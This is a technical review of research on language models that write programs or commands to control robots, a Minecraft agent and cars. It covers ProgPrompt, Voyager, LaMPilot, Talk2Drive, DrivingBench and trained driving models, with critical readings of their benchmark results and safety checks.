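The assertion states what must be true before the next action, and the line below it gives a recovery action to take if it is false. This syntax isn't valid Python, so a special interpreter runs it. In the simulated household where Singh and colleagues ran most of their tests, the interpreter checked each assertion by giving a language model a description of the relevant objects and asking whether the assertion held. The robot's actions could therefore depend on the current state of the household, but each check required another call to a model.

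GPT-3's plans succeeded 34% of the time on ten household tasks, each run five times. Success fell to 28% without assertions in the examples, 30% without comments and 18% without either. A version with a prompt in ordinary language never completed a task. The stricter format therefore helped, but the samples are small, and the ordinary-language version also needed an extra trained network to convert its sentences into actions.

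Longer tasks remained difficult. The two longest, washing a plate and microwaving salmon, never succeeded; their reference solutions took 18 and 11 actions. This was partly because the scoring accepted only one final arrangement of objects, even when others were reasonable. But the assertions also missed some problems, such as when the agent found an object in a closed cabinet and the plan might not include opening the door.

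Singh and colleagues also had a real robot arm put fruit and bottles on plates and in containers, and it nearly always succeeded. They left the assertions out of this test because their setup couldn't reliably track the scene's state, so the test shows only that the model could put a few pick-and-place actions in a sensible order.

### What a loop or a computed coordinate adds

SayCan can repeat a skill without a loop, because it selects again after each one. The advantage of a loop is that the program can test when to stop without running the language model. An assertion in *ProgPrompt* is more limited, because it can trigger a recovery action once but doesn't keep retrying until the condition holds. Singh and colleagues left numerical measurements and more complex control flow to future work.

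One function that takes a coordinate can replace many separate skills. On a table one metre square with a possible target every 5 cm, a robot with a separate skill for each target would need about 400 skills per object, while `put_first_on_second` needs only an object and a position. A model could also fill in that position directly, but a program is useful when the position depends on what the robot sees. For example, to find the midpoint between two bowls, the program can locate both bowls and calculate the point between them.

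The evidence is better for coordinates than for loops. Code did far better than words on the 51 geometry questions, and the planner that used words couldn't attempt the geometry tasks in simulation at all. But none of the 14 types of instruction in that simulation required the robot to wait until something in the scene changed. Liang and colleagues demonstrated this kind of behaviour, for instance with a robot that circled a stool until it saw a banana, but they didn't measure how often it worked. *Beyond NL2Code* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) still lists control loops among the things that let a program produce behaviour that extends over time, and the overtaking example also depends on a loop.

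### Programs that improve through use

Liang and colleagues tried having a language model correct faulty code, but dropped the idea because the corrections were inconsistent. In *Voyager*, Wang and colleagues built their whole system around correction, using the more capable GPT-4. Their Minecraft agent works in a cycle:

1. GPT-4 proposes a task, based on the agent's possessions, its surroundings and the tasks it has completed or failed.
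2. The software finds the five most relevant programs in the skill library and adds them to the prompt, along with the basic control functions.
3. GPT-4 writes a program in JavaScript, and the agent runs it in the game.
4. The software collects any error messages and progress reports.
5. A second GPT-4 prompt judges whether the agent completed the task and, if not, suggests what to change.
6. If the task is complete, the software stores the program. Otherwise GPT-4 revises it, and after four unsuccessful rounds the agent moves on to another task.

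In one case, GPT-4 wrote a program to make an acacia axe, which doesn't exist in Minecraft. After an error message showed that there was no such item, GPT-4 revised the program to make a wooden axe. Other messages listed missing materials, such as two more planks needed to make sticks. Wang and colleagues had written many of these messages into the control functions.

The control functions also handle many of the steps in a task. `mineBlock` finds nearby blocks of a given type and collects them, and `killMob` fights a creature and picks up what it drops. `exploreUntil` moves the agent in a chosen direction until time runs out or a condition written by GPT-4 becomes true, which makes it close to an option with an adjustable termination condition. The stored program for making wooden planks calls an earlier one for collecting wood if the agent has none.

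This cycle would be harder to run on a robot. The game gives the self-check an exact list of the agent's possessions, and Wang and colleagues excluded building and planting tasks because the agent couldn't confirm they were done without seeing the screen. Error messages also help a robot less. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) points out that a robot may reach for something beyond its range without causing a program error.

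The agent found 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as AutoGPT, the best of the three other agents. Wang and colleagues also counted the rounds each agent needed to reach each level of tools. The table gives the average, with the number of successful runs out of three in brackets.

| Agent | Wooden | Stone | Iron | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGPT | 92 (3) | 94 (3) | 135 (3) | Never |
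| *Voyager* without the skill library | 7 (3) | 9 (3) | 29 (3) | Never |
| *Voyager* | 6 (3) | 11 (3) | 21 (3) | 102 (1) |

The other two agents, ReAct and Reflexion, didn't reach wooden tools. *Voyager* was much faster than AutoGPT, but it kept most of that advantage without the library. The library made no clear difference for wooden and stone tools. It may have helped with iron, though the results varied a lot between runs, and the diamond result comes from a single successful run. The tests in a new world, such as making the golden sword, and the longer exploration test are better evidence for the library. In the exploration test, the agent without the library found fewer and fewer new items over time.

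Other parts of the system had larger effects. When Wang and colleagues replaced GPT-4's choice of tasks with a random order, the agent found 93% fewer items, since many tasks need tools or materials from earlier ones. Removing the self-check cut the number by 73%. The agent found 5.7 times as many items when GPT-4 wrote the code as when the older GPT-3.5 did.

None of these results tests whether programs are a better action space than low-level commands. AutoGPT, ReAct and Reflexion also wrote code in these experiments, so *Voyager*'s lead over them must come from something else. Wang and colleagues declined to compare *Voyager* with agents that use pixels and low-level controls. Their table of five earlier Minecraft agents includes three that used a keyboard and mouse, but it compares only features and gives no scores.

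## What has been shown when programs drive cars?

The main experiment with language model programs in driving is LaMPilot, which Ma and colleagues built as an add-on to conventional driving software. When a passenger makes a request, a language model writes a program for it, and the driving software carries out the program in a simulator.

### How LaMPilot works

The model receives only text. Its prompt contains the passenger's instruction, the documentation for the available functions and a plain-English description of the traffic, which software writes from the simulator's data. In one example, the car is travelling at 31.3 metres per second on a five-lane highway, 25.7 metres behind a car travelling at 22.1 metres per second. These figures are exact, so the model never has to handle camera errors such as a missed car or a misjudged distance.

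The functions come in four groups:

- Ego functions return the car's own state and settings, such as its target speed, and can send the passenger a message.
- Perception functions report on lanes, stop signs and other vehicles, for example the nearest car ahead in a given lane.
- Planning functions check whether a lane is safe to enter and set the route through the next junction.
- Control functions set the target lane, the target speed and the time gap to the car in front, or run the autopilot.

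The lane-change program shown earlier is a Python generator, a function that can pause and later continue from the same point. On each pass through the loop, `autopilot` computes an acceleration and a steering angle. `yield` sends this pair to the simulator and pauses the program. One time step later, the program continues and checks the lane again. If a program raises an error, the car falls back on the autopilot.

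Readable code can still contain odd decisions. In the revised paper, Ma and colleagues print a program that a language model wrote for overtaking the car in front. Both cars are travelling at 31.1 metres per second (about 112 kilometres per hour), and the program sets the target speed to 1.5 times the other car's speed, or 168 kilometres per hour. It doesn't lower the target after passing. The documentation for `set_target_speed` gives no upper limit.

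### Safety inside the functions

Because language models respond too slowly to avoid a collision, Ma and colleagues left that job to the functions. They drew on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a model that Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed in 2017. It defines a minimum distance between two cars in the same lane, such that the rear car can always stop in time even if the front car brakes as hard as it can:

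d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / 2b_min − v_f² / 2b_max

If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero. v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's reaction time. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the rear car accelerates at rate a until it reacts and then brakes at only b_min, while the front car brakes at b_max from the start. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before reacting, the third gives its braking distance, and the last subtracts the front car's braking distance.

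For the two cars in the traffic description above, the minimum distance is about 90 metres, assuming a reaction time of half a second, an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, and braking rates of 5 for the rear car and 8 for the front car. If both cars can brake at 8, the minimum is about 51 metres. The scene starts with a gap of 25.7 metres, well below both minimums.

In the revised paper, Ma and colleagues describe their safeguards as "safety heuristics" inspired by Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. They don't say that their functions enforce this formula, and "safety heuristics" seems the more accurate description. According to its documentation, `is_safe_enter` checks whether the car could enter a lane without it or the car behind having to brake harder than a set limit, by default 5 metres per second squared. The autopilot normally follows the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a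 standard rule that sets a car's acceleration from its own speed and the distance and relative speed of the car in front. Ma and colleagues also say that hard constraints in the functions prevent unsafe actions whatever the model writes, but some of the generated programs did crash the car.

### The benchmark and its results

The benchmark has 4,900 scenes in HighwayEnv, a simple simulator that researchers often use to study driving decisions. Each scene has an instruction, 7.6 words long on average, and a test for success. A lane change succeeds when the car is in the target lane and pointing along it, and an overtake succeeds when the car is far enough ahead of the car it passed. The car has 60 seconds to complete the task, and any collision counts as a failure.

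Ma and colleagues had five language models write programs in three ways: with no examples, with three examples by a human programmer, or with a store of earlier programs that a person had approved. To build that store, a person commented on the model's programs in 100 scenes outside the test set, and the model revised them. The table shows completion rates, with collision rates in brackets.

| Model | No examples | Three examples | Human feedback |
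|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 20.4% (0.0%) | 63.3% (1.0%) | 32.7% (0.9%) |
| PaLM 2 | 35.7% (3.1%) | 71.4% (3.1%) | 45.5% (0.0%) |
| ChatGPT | 40.8% (1.0%) | 83.7% (4.1%) | 80.9% (0.9%) |
| GPT-4 | 72.4% (4.1%) | 84.7% (1.0%) | 92.7% (0.9%) |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 74.5% (3.1%) | 80.6% (1.0%) | 87.3% (0.9%) |

A licensed driver using the arrow keys completed 98.0% of tasks without a collision. Feedback helped the two GPT-4 models, but Llama 2 and PaLM 2 did much worse with feedback than with three fixed examples. Ma and colleagues don't explain the drop. Perhaps the weaker models wrote too few good programs for the store to be useful.

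The collision rates are based on very few crashes. Both versions of the paper say the test set had 500 scenes, but the reported collision rates of 4.1% and 0.9% are impossible with 500 scenes, because every rate would be a multiple of 0.2%. All the percentages fit 98 scenes, or 110 for the tests with human feedback. If those were the actual test sizes, GPT-4 crashed four times without examples, once with examples and once with feedback. One crash in 110 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to about 5%, so the results can't show whether feedback made GPT-4 safer. But the rise in completed tasks, from 71 of 98 to 102 of 110, is too large to plausibly be due to chance.

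The benchmark also gives each driver an overall score:

driving score = completion rate × (0.5 TTC + 0.3 SV + 0.2 TE) − 500 × collision rate

The three terms in brackets are averages over the completed tasks, each out of 100. TTC is based on time to collision, SV is higher for a steadier speed, and TE is higher for a faster finish. Rates enter the formula as fractions, so each percentage point of collisions lowers the score by five points. GPT-4 scored 28.5 without examples, 55.9 with them and 64.0 with feedback, and the human driver scored 84.6. Putting the published averages into the formula gives about 61 instead of 64.0 for GPT-4 with feedback, and 87 instead of 84.6 for the human driver. The other rows agree to within a point.

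A bigger problem is that the time-to-collision term can score a normal overtake far worse than a near miss. If the shortest time in a run, τ, is between zero and two seconds, the score is 100 − 1/τ, with a minimum of zero. A car half a second from a crash scores 98. The formula for τ gives the time until two cars are closest together, whether or not they would collide. When a car safely passes another in the next lane, τ falls towards zero just before they draw level, and the score drops with it. This may be why GPT-4 had a lower time-to-collision score than IDM, which never changes lanes. The completion and collision rates are better guides than the overall score.

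### What the published version changed

Ma and colleagues published the revised paper in 2024 at CVPR, a major computer vision conference. The results table didn't change from the first version. They renamed the planning functions "navigation" functions and described the scenes as "semi-human-annotated" instead of "human-annotated". They also corrected two formulas that, as first printed, gave higher scores for uneven speed and for taking longer. These errors were probably misprints, since the scores didn't change.

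The new abstract leaves out GPT-4's completion rate and its "minimal" collision rate of 0.9%. The revised introduction drops the argument about extended, compositional actions. The methods section keeps a weaker version, that programs have the "inherent potential" to express such actions.

### Why the benchmark doesn't test the argument for programs

Apart from the human driver, the models were compared only with two rule-based systems that don't receive the instruction. IDM completed 20.4% of tasks because normal driving sometimes satisfies a request. MOBIL, which adds lane changes when they would help the car make progress, completed 15.3%. Neither system crashed. GPT-4 naturally follows instructions better than these systems, so the comparison doesn't show whether it should write programs.

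The autopilot follows IDM by default, so IDM's result is roughly how the car performs without a program. Llama 2's results without examples are almost identical to IDM's, including the same completion rate and time-to-collision score. Most of its programs probably failed or did nothing, leaving the autopilot to drive.

Ma and colleagues did not directly test programs against other kinds of output. They could have given GPT-4 the same traffic descriptions and had it output acceleration and steering, or choose from a list of named manoeuvres, instead of writing a program. The only driver in the experiment who used anything like low-level commands was the person with the arrow keys, who did better than every program.

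The tasks are also a weak test of long-horizon control. In about half of the scenes, the task is to change speed or following distance, which often takes one line of code. Overtaking, the paper's original example of a task that needs programs, accounts for 8.2% of scenes. If the test set has the same mix, it contains about eight overtakes, and the paper doesn't report their results separately.

### Longer routes in CARLA

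Members of the same group later tried the approach in CARLA, a more realistic 3D simulator. In *LLM4AD*, Cui, Ma and colleagues (2024) had a language model write programs to drive 26 test routes. The model received directions in words, and the traffic descriptions again came from the simulator's own data. CARLA's driving score multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty factor that falls with each collision or traffic violation.

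| Driver | Route completed | Penalty factor | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs, no examples | 48.7% | 0.00 | 0.0 |
| Programs, three examples | 65.3% | 0.31 | 17.3 |
| Programs, human feedback | 95.1% | 0.68 | 65.4 |
| Roach, a trained network | 100.0% | 0.63 | 63.4 |
| TCP's expert, a trained network | 95.8% | 0.71 | 68.1 |

With feedback, the model could draw on 50 stored code snippets, and it drove about as well as the two networks, which had also trained with the simulator's exact data. This is better evidence that generated programs can handle a whole drive than LaMPilot's benchmark provides. But without the stored snippets the programs were very poor, and this experiment also lacks a version in which the same model controls the car directly.

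Cui and colleagues give an example of a program that could cause a crash. The car is stationary, 6.8 metres behind another stationary car, and the passenger says it can start driving. The program checks once for a stopped car within five metres, finds none, and drives off at the speed limit. Cui and colleagues attribute such failures to the model being too slow to reassess the situation at every time step. In this case, though, a loop could have repeated the check without another call to the model, as in the lane-change program. The function for driving forward could also have stopped the car, as LaMPilot's autopilot is meant to do.

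They concluded that language models shouldn't have direct control over a car's safety-critical functions.

### Talk2Drive on a test track

Their system for real cars, Talk2Drive, gives the model a much smaller role. A passenger speaks to a self-driving Lexus, and GPT-4, running in the cloud, writes a few commands that change the settings of Autoware, an open-source driving system. When asked "Could you drive more conservatively?", for example, it sets a target speed of 40 kilometres per hour and changes how far ahead the steering controller looks along its path. The car checks that the code is in a valid format and that the values are safe and feasible, rejecting, for instance, a speed above the limit or a move left from the leftmost lane.

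Seven people tried Talk2Drive on a test track and in a car park. GPT-4 typically took 1.2 to 1.8 seconds to respond. The main measure was how often people took over because they were dissatisfied with the driving. Participants also tried a system that reacted to keywords such as "accelerate", and they didn't know which system they were using. The takeover rate was lower with Talk2Drive in all nine combinations of setting and phrasing, ranging from 0 to 0.31, compared with 0.07 to 0.77 for the keyword system. In a separate test with three drivers, storing and using each driver's earlier feedback lowered the rate further for all three.

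Talk2Drive seems good at interpreting vague requests, but its safety results are harder to judge. In left turns where the car did not yield, the shortest time to collision averaged 0.89 to 1.04 seconds, depending on how the request was phrased. Human drivers averaged 1.14 seconds. All these averages are below the researchers' safety threshold of 1.5 seconds.

These tests provide very little evidence about programs as extended actions. The printed example has no loop or condition, and a fixed template with a few numbers to fill in would work just as well. The group's next system takes nearly that approach. A smaller model inside the car outputs six numbers, instead of code, to adjust the speed and steering controllers.

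### LangProp's trained driving code

LaMPilot's model writes a new program for each request. Ishida, Corrado and colleagues (2024), in *LangProp*, instead used a model to improve one driving program over many rounds, much as engineers train a neural network. The method works as follows:

1. GPT-3.5 receives a description of the function to write and produces several versions.
2. The software runs each version on a batch of example situations and compares its answers with the correct ones. A version that raises an error gets a penalty.
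3. It ranks the versions by their average score, giving more weight to recent batches when the training data changes over time.
4. For the best versions, it finds the situations where they did worst and sends these to GPT-3.5 with the code, the correct answers and any error messages.
5. GPT-3.5 writes several revisions of each version, and the best old and new versions go on to the next round.

Ishida and colleagues first tried this on CartPole, a simulated task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. GPT-3.5's first attempt scored 9.9 out of 500. In nine of ten training runs, the method reached the maximum score within ten rounds. It needed about 10,000 simulated time steps, compared with about 80,000 for a standard reinforcement learning method.

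Ishida and colleagues wrote an expert driver by hand for CARLA and used it to supply correct answers. It steers toward a point four metres ahead and picks a speed that leaves a two-second margin to anything in its path. The code GPT-3.5 wrote could learn by copying this expert or from rewards. The researchers call the result a first proof of concept.

Since the car runs only the finished code, GPT-3.5's slowness doesn't matter on the road, and the researchers can test the program on thousands of situations before a drive. Such testing is impossible for a program that a model has just written at a passenger's request. But LangProp's program chooses only the car's immediate action at each step, as a trained network does, so it isn't evidence that programs suit extended manoeuvres. The advantage the researchers claim for code is that people can read and check it.

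### Work since 2025

Few researchers have followed LaMPilot in having language models write code to drive cars. Cui and colleagues' review tabulates 31 driving systems that use language models, and only three of them output code: LaMPilot, Talk2Drive and LangProp. Most of the others output trajectories, named actions or control signals. More recently, Ramabadran and colleagues had general-purpose models steer a real car directly.

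*ADRD* (2025) uses language models with rule-based driving decisions. In *COvolve* (2026), a language model develops both driving programs and increasingly difficult environments to test them in. For CARLA, the model is prompted to improve an existing program by making exactly one structural change. The program must return steering, throttle and brake values at each step, and must stop the car if its input is invalid. The generated code therefore handles low-level control, which LaMPilot was designed to keep away from the model.

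Code can also help to drive a car without a language model writing it. *CodeWAM* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a fixed program to predict how the car would move under each of several candidate plans. For example, a plan to correct to the right may look safe but be awkward if the car is still turning left. A trained network predicts what would happen in the surrounding scene, and the system picks a plan using both predictions. The system scored 93.6 on the NAVSIM driving benchmark, compared with 91.7 for the next best system in the paper. The result supports using explicit vehicle models, but the program never chooses a manoeuvre.

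In *doPlan*, Roy, Tandon and colleagues (2026) collected the best recent material for testing LaMPilot's original argument. They showed people recordings of real drives, lasting from 30 seconds to eight and a half minutes, and asked them what they would have told a taxi driver to produce the same behaviour. The 5,154 instructions include multi-stage requests, such as staying in the current lane until the car has passed some roadworks and then moving over for an exit. Instructions for the longest recordings average 27.8 words, nearly four times LaMPilot's average.

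Roy and colleagues tested four models that predict a trajectory for the next five seconds. They could match 2,161 instructions to a later manoeuvre, which began a median of 24.6 seconds after the models made their predictions. Only 9.8% of these manoeuvres began within five seconds. The exact delay depends partly on how the researchers cut the recordings, since nobody recorded when a passenger would have spoken, but short recordings showed the same pattern. Most of these manoeuvres begin too late to appear in a five-second trajectory, so another part of the system has to store the instruction and start the manoeuvre at the right time.

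A program could loop until the car has passed the roadworks, then change lanes. Roy and colleagues didn't test any systems that write programs, so whether this would work is still unknown. LaMPilot's functions would not be enough for this, because they can detect stop signs and other vehicles but not roadworks or motorway exits.

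## What happens when the model steers the car itself?

LaMPilot did not let language models steer directly because they respond too slowly. In September 2026, Ramabadran and colleagues let four language models steer a real car in their *DrivingBench* test. The car could keep moving while a model computed its next action.

### Four models on a cone course

The Toyota Corolla had a small computer on the windscreen, which ran a modified version of openpilot. Each model ran on a laptop inside an agent application such as Codex or Claude Code, and had three tools:

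- `observe` returns camera images, the car's speed and steering, and the time left on the current command.
- `set_motion` sets a direction, a steering percentage, a speed of 0.5 to 3.5 metres per second and a duration of 5 to 60 seconds.
- `stop_now` applies the brakes.

A new command replaces the current one immediately. If a command runs out before the next one arrives, the car brakes. A person sat in the driver's seat with a foot over the brake and ended any attempt in which the car left the course.

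The course ran for 127 metres between lines of cones, with a left turn, two right turns and some gentle bends. Each model had up to three attempts in a single conversation and wrote a short reflection after each failure. A model's progress was the furthest point the car reached along the centre line while staying within four metres of it.

| Model | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | Median wait before a command | Commands that replaced a running one |
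|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49% | 100% | Not needed | 4.9 s | 4 of 30 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9% | 10% | 45% | 22.2 s | 0 of 12 |
| Grok 4.6 | 8% | 11% | 10% | 12.5 s | 0 of 5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 6% | 5.4 s | 1 of 6 |

GPT-6 Astra reached the finish zone 4 minutes and 44 seconds after its first command. The researchers estimate that a person would need well under a minute. Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol never got past the first corner. Each model had only one conversation, so the ranking could change with more trials. The percentages also depend on the four-metre limit. With a three-metre limit, GPT-6 Astra's first attempt would score 17% instead of 49%.

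The most common problem was perception. Eight of the eleven attempts ended at the first corner, where the models placed the lane on the wrong side of a diagonal line of cones. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, treated green cones as the left edge and red ones as the right, but the colours had no meaning.

Delay made such mistakes harder to correct. Grok 4.6 sent the last command of its second attempt 17 seconds after its latest image, and the car had rolled 7.4 metres by then. Claude Fable 5.1 usually let its commands run out and reasoned while the car was stopped. In its second attempt, the car was moving only 15% of the time. Stopping is safer, but this car can't turn its wheels until it starts rolling. A steering change took about 4.0 seconds to build up from rest, compared with 1.9 seconds when the car was already moving.

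After its first failure, GPT-6 Astra proposed shorter movements and lower speeds near bends. In its second attempt, its commanded speed never exceeded 0.8 metres per second, about half its earlier maximum, and it checked the cameras 33 times instead of 13. A car can go slowly enough to make the delay tolerable in an empty parking lot, but not on a motorway.

### Why the researchers gave up planned paths

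In earlier versions of the test, the models planned a path and the software steered the car along it. A model could give the path as points in metres, as a line on the camera image or as a series of curves.

Each path started from the car's position in an old image. In one trial run, the car moved 2.4 metres while the model was planning, and the software rejected a good turn because the car's steering no longer matched the start of the path. Ramabadran and colleagues tried shifting each path to the car's current position. This stopped the rejections, but the model still had no measure of how late its plans were arriving. In the final version, a command starts when the car accepts it, and the tools report the time and the age of the image so the model can allow for the delay.

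Another reason for the change was that the models were poor at judging metres and curvature from a picture, but could easily compare the steering percentage they had requested with the percentage the car reported. Rejected paths also wasted time, since each one required another full turn from the model. The final software limits an excessive steering request to what the car can do instead of rejecting it.

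These lessons come from development, and the researchers say they made no controlled comparison of the interfaces. The final version differs from the first in several ways, so nobody knows how much each change helped, or whether GPT-6 Astra could have finished the course with paths.

The new commands are still temporally extended actions, like options that run until a timer expires or the model interrupts them. GPT-6 Astra's successful run lasted 322 seconds and used 24 commands, about one every 13 seconds, while openpilot's control loop ran about 32,000 times. So *DrivingBench* is a poor example of the step-by-step control that programs were supposed to improve on.

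Unlike the lane-change program, these commands can't stop when a condition is met, such as the car being parallel to the cones. A program could also look up the lane's position as it ran, which would avoid the outdated starting points that spoiled the planned paths. But it would need a function that finds the lane between the cones, and that was the task the models did worst.

### What trained driving models output

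The four models in *DrivingBench* probably had little or no training in driving, unlike vision-language-action models for cars, which learn from driving data. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists two kinds of output besides the waypoints and direct control values described earlier. One is continuous curves for the car's speed and the sharpness of its turn. The other is language, which ranges from "turn left" to coordinates written as text.

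A model that outputs waypoints normally replaces its plan long before the car reaches the end of it. The system in *Commit2Drive* (Zhang, Shum and Breckon, 2026) sets the car's speed with six waypoints covering the next three seconds. It takes about 0.26 seconds to produce a plan, so a car running it continuously would follow roughly the first quarter of a second of each plan and discard the rest.

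Larger models take longer to plan. Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model with 10 billion parameters, needs 717 milliseconds per plan on a workstation graphics card. *FlashDrive* (2026) cuts this to 151 milliseconds, partly by reusing computation from overlapping video frames. The accuracy of the model's 6.4-second trajectories barely changes.

*AutoVLA* (Zhou, Cai and colleagues, 2025) uses a single model to reason about the scene and then plan the motion. It converts continuous trajectories into discrete tokens, so the model can write a trajectory much as it writes a sentence. *SteerVLA* (Gao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses two models. The upper one describes a manoeuvre in words, such as "accelerate and make a wide left turn, cautiously monitoring the junction". The lower one turns this description and the camera image into two sets of waypoints. Those a quarter of a second apart set the speed,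 those a metre apart guide the steering, and a conventional controller follows both.

Researchers often compare such systems on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator with situations such as accidents, roadworks and jaywalking pedestrians. The driving score again combines route completion with penalties for infractions. The table lists published scores, each system's computing time, and the distance a car would cover in that time at 50 kilometres per hour. The times for AutoVLA and for SimLingo, an earlier system that SteerVLA builds on, come from *AutoMoT* (2026). The hardware differs between papers, so the times are only roughly comparable.

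| System | Output | Time per decision | Distance at 50 km/h | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SteerVLA | Manoeuvre in words, then waypoints | 2.5 s | 35 m | 90.7 |
| SimLingo | Waypoints | 0.43 s | 6 m | 85.1 |
| AutoVLA | Trajectory as tokens | 1.1 s, or 10.5 s in slow mode | 15 m or 146 m | 78.8 |
| Commit2Drive | Speed decision, then waypoints | 0.26 s | 4 m | 78.5 |

A model can get a high driving score and still fail many routes. *Learning Agent-Centric Vision-Language-Action World Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) defines success on this benchmark as reaching the target without a safety-critical infraction. Zhang and colleagues list SimLingo as succeeding on 67% of routes, AutoVLA on 58% and Commit2Drive on 56%.

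These scores also leave out most of the effect of delay. Gao and colleagues query both of SteerVLA's models 20 times per simulated second, though one query takes 2.5 seconds to compute. One second of simulated driving therefore takes about 50 seconds of computing, while the simulated traffic is paused. SteerVLA has the best score in the table, but it couldn't drive a real car this way. The researchers leave speeding it up to later work.

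### What an old command costs

Li, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz*, measured the effect of a much smaller delay. They modified LMDrive, a language-guided system that runs its model on every other step of a 20-hertz simulation and repeats the previous command on the other steps. In their version, a large model updates its record of the scene only five times a second. A small network combines this record with the newest camera image and outputs waypoints at every step.

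Another test isolated the effect of fresh commands by running the same small network on every other step. The car then completed 82.1% of its routes on average, compared with 94.0% when it received a new command every step. It also ran a third fewer red lights per kilometre. Half of the commands in the slower version were only a twentieth of a second out of date, so even a short delay can matter.

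The driving score didn't improve, however. It was 34.0 with repeated commands and 32.9 with fresh ones, a difference within the normal variation between runs. Fresh commands took the car further along its route, but this gave it more opportunities to commit infractions, which cancelled out the gain in completion. The extra distance doesn't fully explain the infractions, because the new system also hit other vehicles more often per kilometre, 11.2 times compared with 3.2 for the original LMDrive.

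Another way to handle delay is to let the car continue without new output from the model. *ROSE-Drive* (2026) stores the current task and keeps updating it from new observations, while existing plans and skills control the car. In simulation, the system skipped the driving model on about 71% of steps, and its median delay with SimLingo fell by 80%. The average fell by less, from 539 to 281 milliseconds, because the occasional full update is still slow. The car keeps acting between calls to the model, as it would with a program, but the trained driving models write no code.

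### Named manoeuvres

SteerVLA's results suggest that describing a manoeuvre before planning the motion can help. SimLingo, which does both in one model, scored 85.9 in Gao and colleagues' own comparison. Two separate models trained with the same manoeuvre labels scored 88.8, and more detailed labels together with written reasoning raised this to 90.7. The model that describes the manoeuvre chooses a new one at every step, 20 times per simulated second, so the improvement can't come from committing to a manoeuvre for longer. It may come from the extra detail in the description or from using two models instead of one.

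A driving model can also name one manoeuvre and plan another. Zhang and colleagues compared the speed decisions that models output, such as slowing down, with the trajectories that the same models planned. In MindDrive, the system on which they based their own, the two conflicted on 83.5% of frames. In one case, MindDrive's stated decision was to keep to a slow or moderate speed, but its planned waypoints made the car accelerate, and the car hit a pedestrian.

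Commit2Drive's training penalises such contradictions. The model chooses to stop, slow down, keep its speed or accelerate, and adds a target value such as the speed to reach. The planner must then produce a matching trajectory. This training cut the disagreement between decision and plan to 1.8%, measured on ten routes, but the stated decision still disagreed with the car's actual motion on 52.4% of frames. Zhang and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to later plans replacing each decision before the three seconds it describes are over.

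The planner receives only the decision, so ordinary code can take the place of the language model in issuing it. The researchers tried this with one rule for red lights and another for imminent collisions, without retraining the planner. A decision from a rule took 5.4 milliseconds instead of 35.5, but the driving score on the ten routes fell from 53.1 to 51.6.

*Counterfactual VLA* describes a model that writes a sequence of named manoeuvres, each with its own time span, and reviews them before acting. This sequence is more like a program than a single manoeuvre is, although its steps are divided by time.

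*Jev with Foresight* (Qu, Chen and Labi, 2026) uses manoeuvres in a more traditional way. Every half second, its system, Jev-AD, chooses one of five actions: change lane to the left, change lane to the right, speed up, slow down or carry on. Before each choice, a small language model predicts how nearby vehicles would move over the next two seconds if the car took each action. Ordinary code then works out whether the car would collide, how close it would come to a collision, and its final lane and speed. Jev, a model that assigns probabilities to a fixed set of answers instead of writing text, receives these results in words and chooses the action. Jev's choice takes about 0.13 seconds, and the whole process takes about 0.25 seconds.

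In 500 simulated trips through a motorway merge, Jev crashed in 26.0% when it received only a description of the scene, and in 2.4% when it also received the language model's predictions of the consequences. The crash rate was nearly as low, at 2.8%, when the code simply assumed that other vehicles would keep their speed and direction. The language model's predictions mainly helped the car to stop when asked, which it did in all 100 trials, compared with 90 under the simpler assumption.

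So most of the safety gain came from doing the geometry in code and giving the model the result. LaMPilot also has code for such checks, but its generated program has to call the right function at the right moment. Jev-AD runs the checks for every available action before every choice. The results are only advice, so the model can still ignore them, but in the merge tests it followed them in 98.7% of the decisions that offered a safe option.

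One of Qu and colleagues' examples closely resembles the lane-change program from the start. A passenger asks to move left while another car is approaching in the left lane at 18 metres per second. Without predictions, Jev changes lane immediately and crashes 0.95 seconds later, but with them it waits 1.5 seconds and changes lane safely. The lane-change program waits using a loop that the language model writes. Here, the loop is part of the surrounding software, which stores the passenger's request and prompts Jev every half second to decide what to do and whether the lane change is complete. Jev doesn't need to write a program, but it has to respond repeatedly while the car waits.

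This only works if the model is fast. With the same predictions, GPT-6-luna, which reasons in text, crashed in 0.6% of trips but took 2.2 seconds per decision. Decisions were due every half second, so the simulator had to wait. Qu and colleagues also gave every model exact positions and speeds instead of camera images, and left steering and speed control to the simulator, so we can't infer from the low crash rates how Jev-AD would perform in a real car.

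### Using code to check a plan

CodeWAM, by Chen and colleagues, uses a fixed program to predict how the car would move under each candidate plan. The program starts with the car's current speed, acceleration and rate of turn. At each small time step, a tracking controller computes a command that would bring the car closer to the plan, and a vehicle model computes how the car would respond.

The program then compares the predicted motion with the motion expected from the previous plan. For a quantity q, such as acceleration, the difference is

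d = √(average of (q_new − q_old)²)

where the average covers the period that both plans share. The program does the same for jerk, which is how quickly the acceleration changes, and for the rate at which the car turns and how quickly that rate changes. Large differences mean that the car would have to change its motion abruptly. The benchmark's own consistency test sets a limit for each quantity, for example 0.7 metres per second squared for acceleration, and a plan must stay within all four.

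Chen and colleagues tested what the program adds by attaching it to DrivoR, an existing planner, without further training. They used NAVHARD, a difficult part of the NAVSIM benchmark. DrivoR proposed 64 plans per scene and, in the version without the program, selected one using its own learned scores.

| How the system chose among 64 plans | Overall score | Plans consistent with the previous one |
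|---|---|---|
| Learned scores only | 54.56 | 40.2% |
| Learned scores and the program | 56.70 | 57.8% |

When the planner used learned scores to choose from 64 plans per scene, 40.2% of its choices were consistent, down from 45.2% when it had only one plan per scene. With the program, consistency rose as the number of plans grew. The program also raised the score of another planner, Hydra-MDP, from 41.16 to 43.35.

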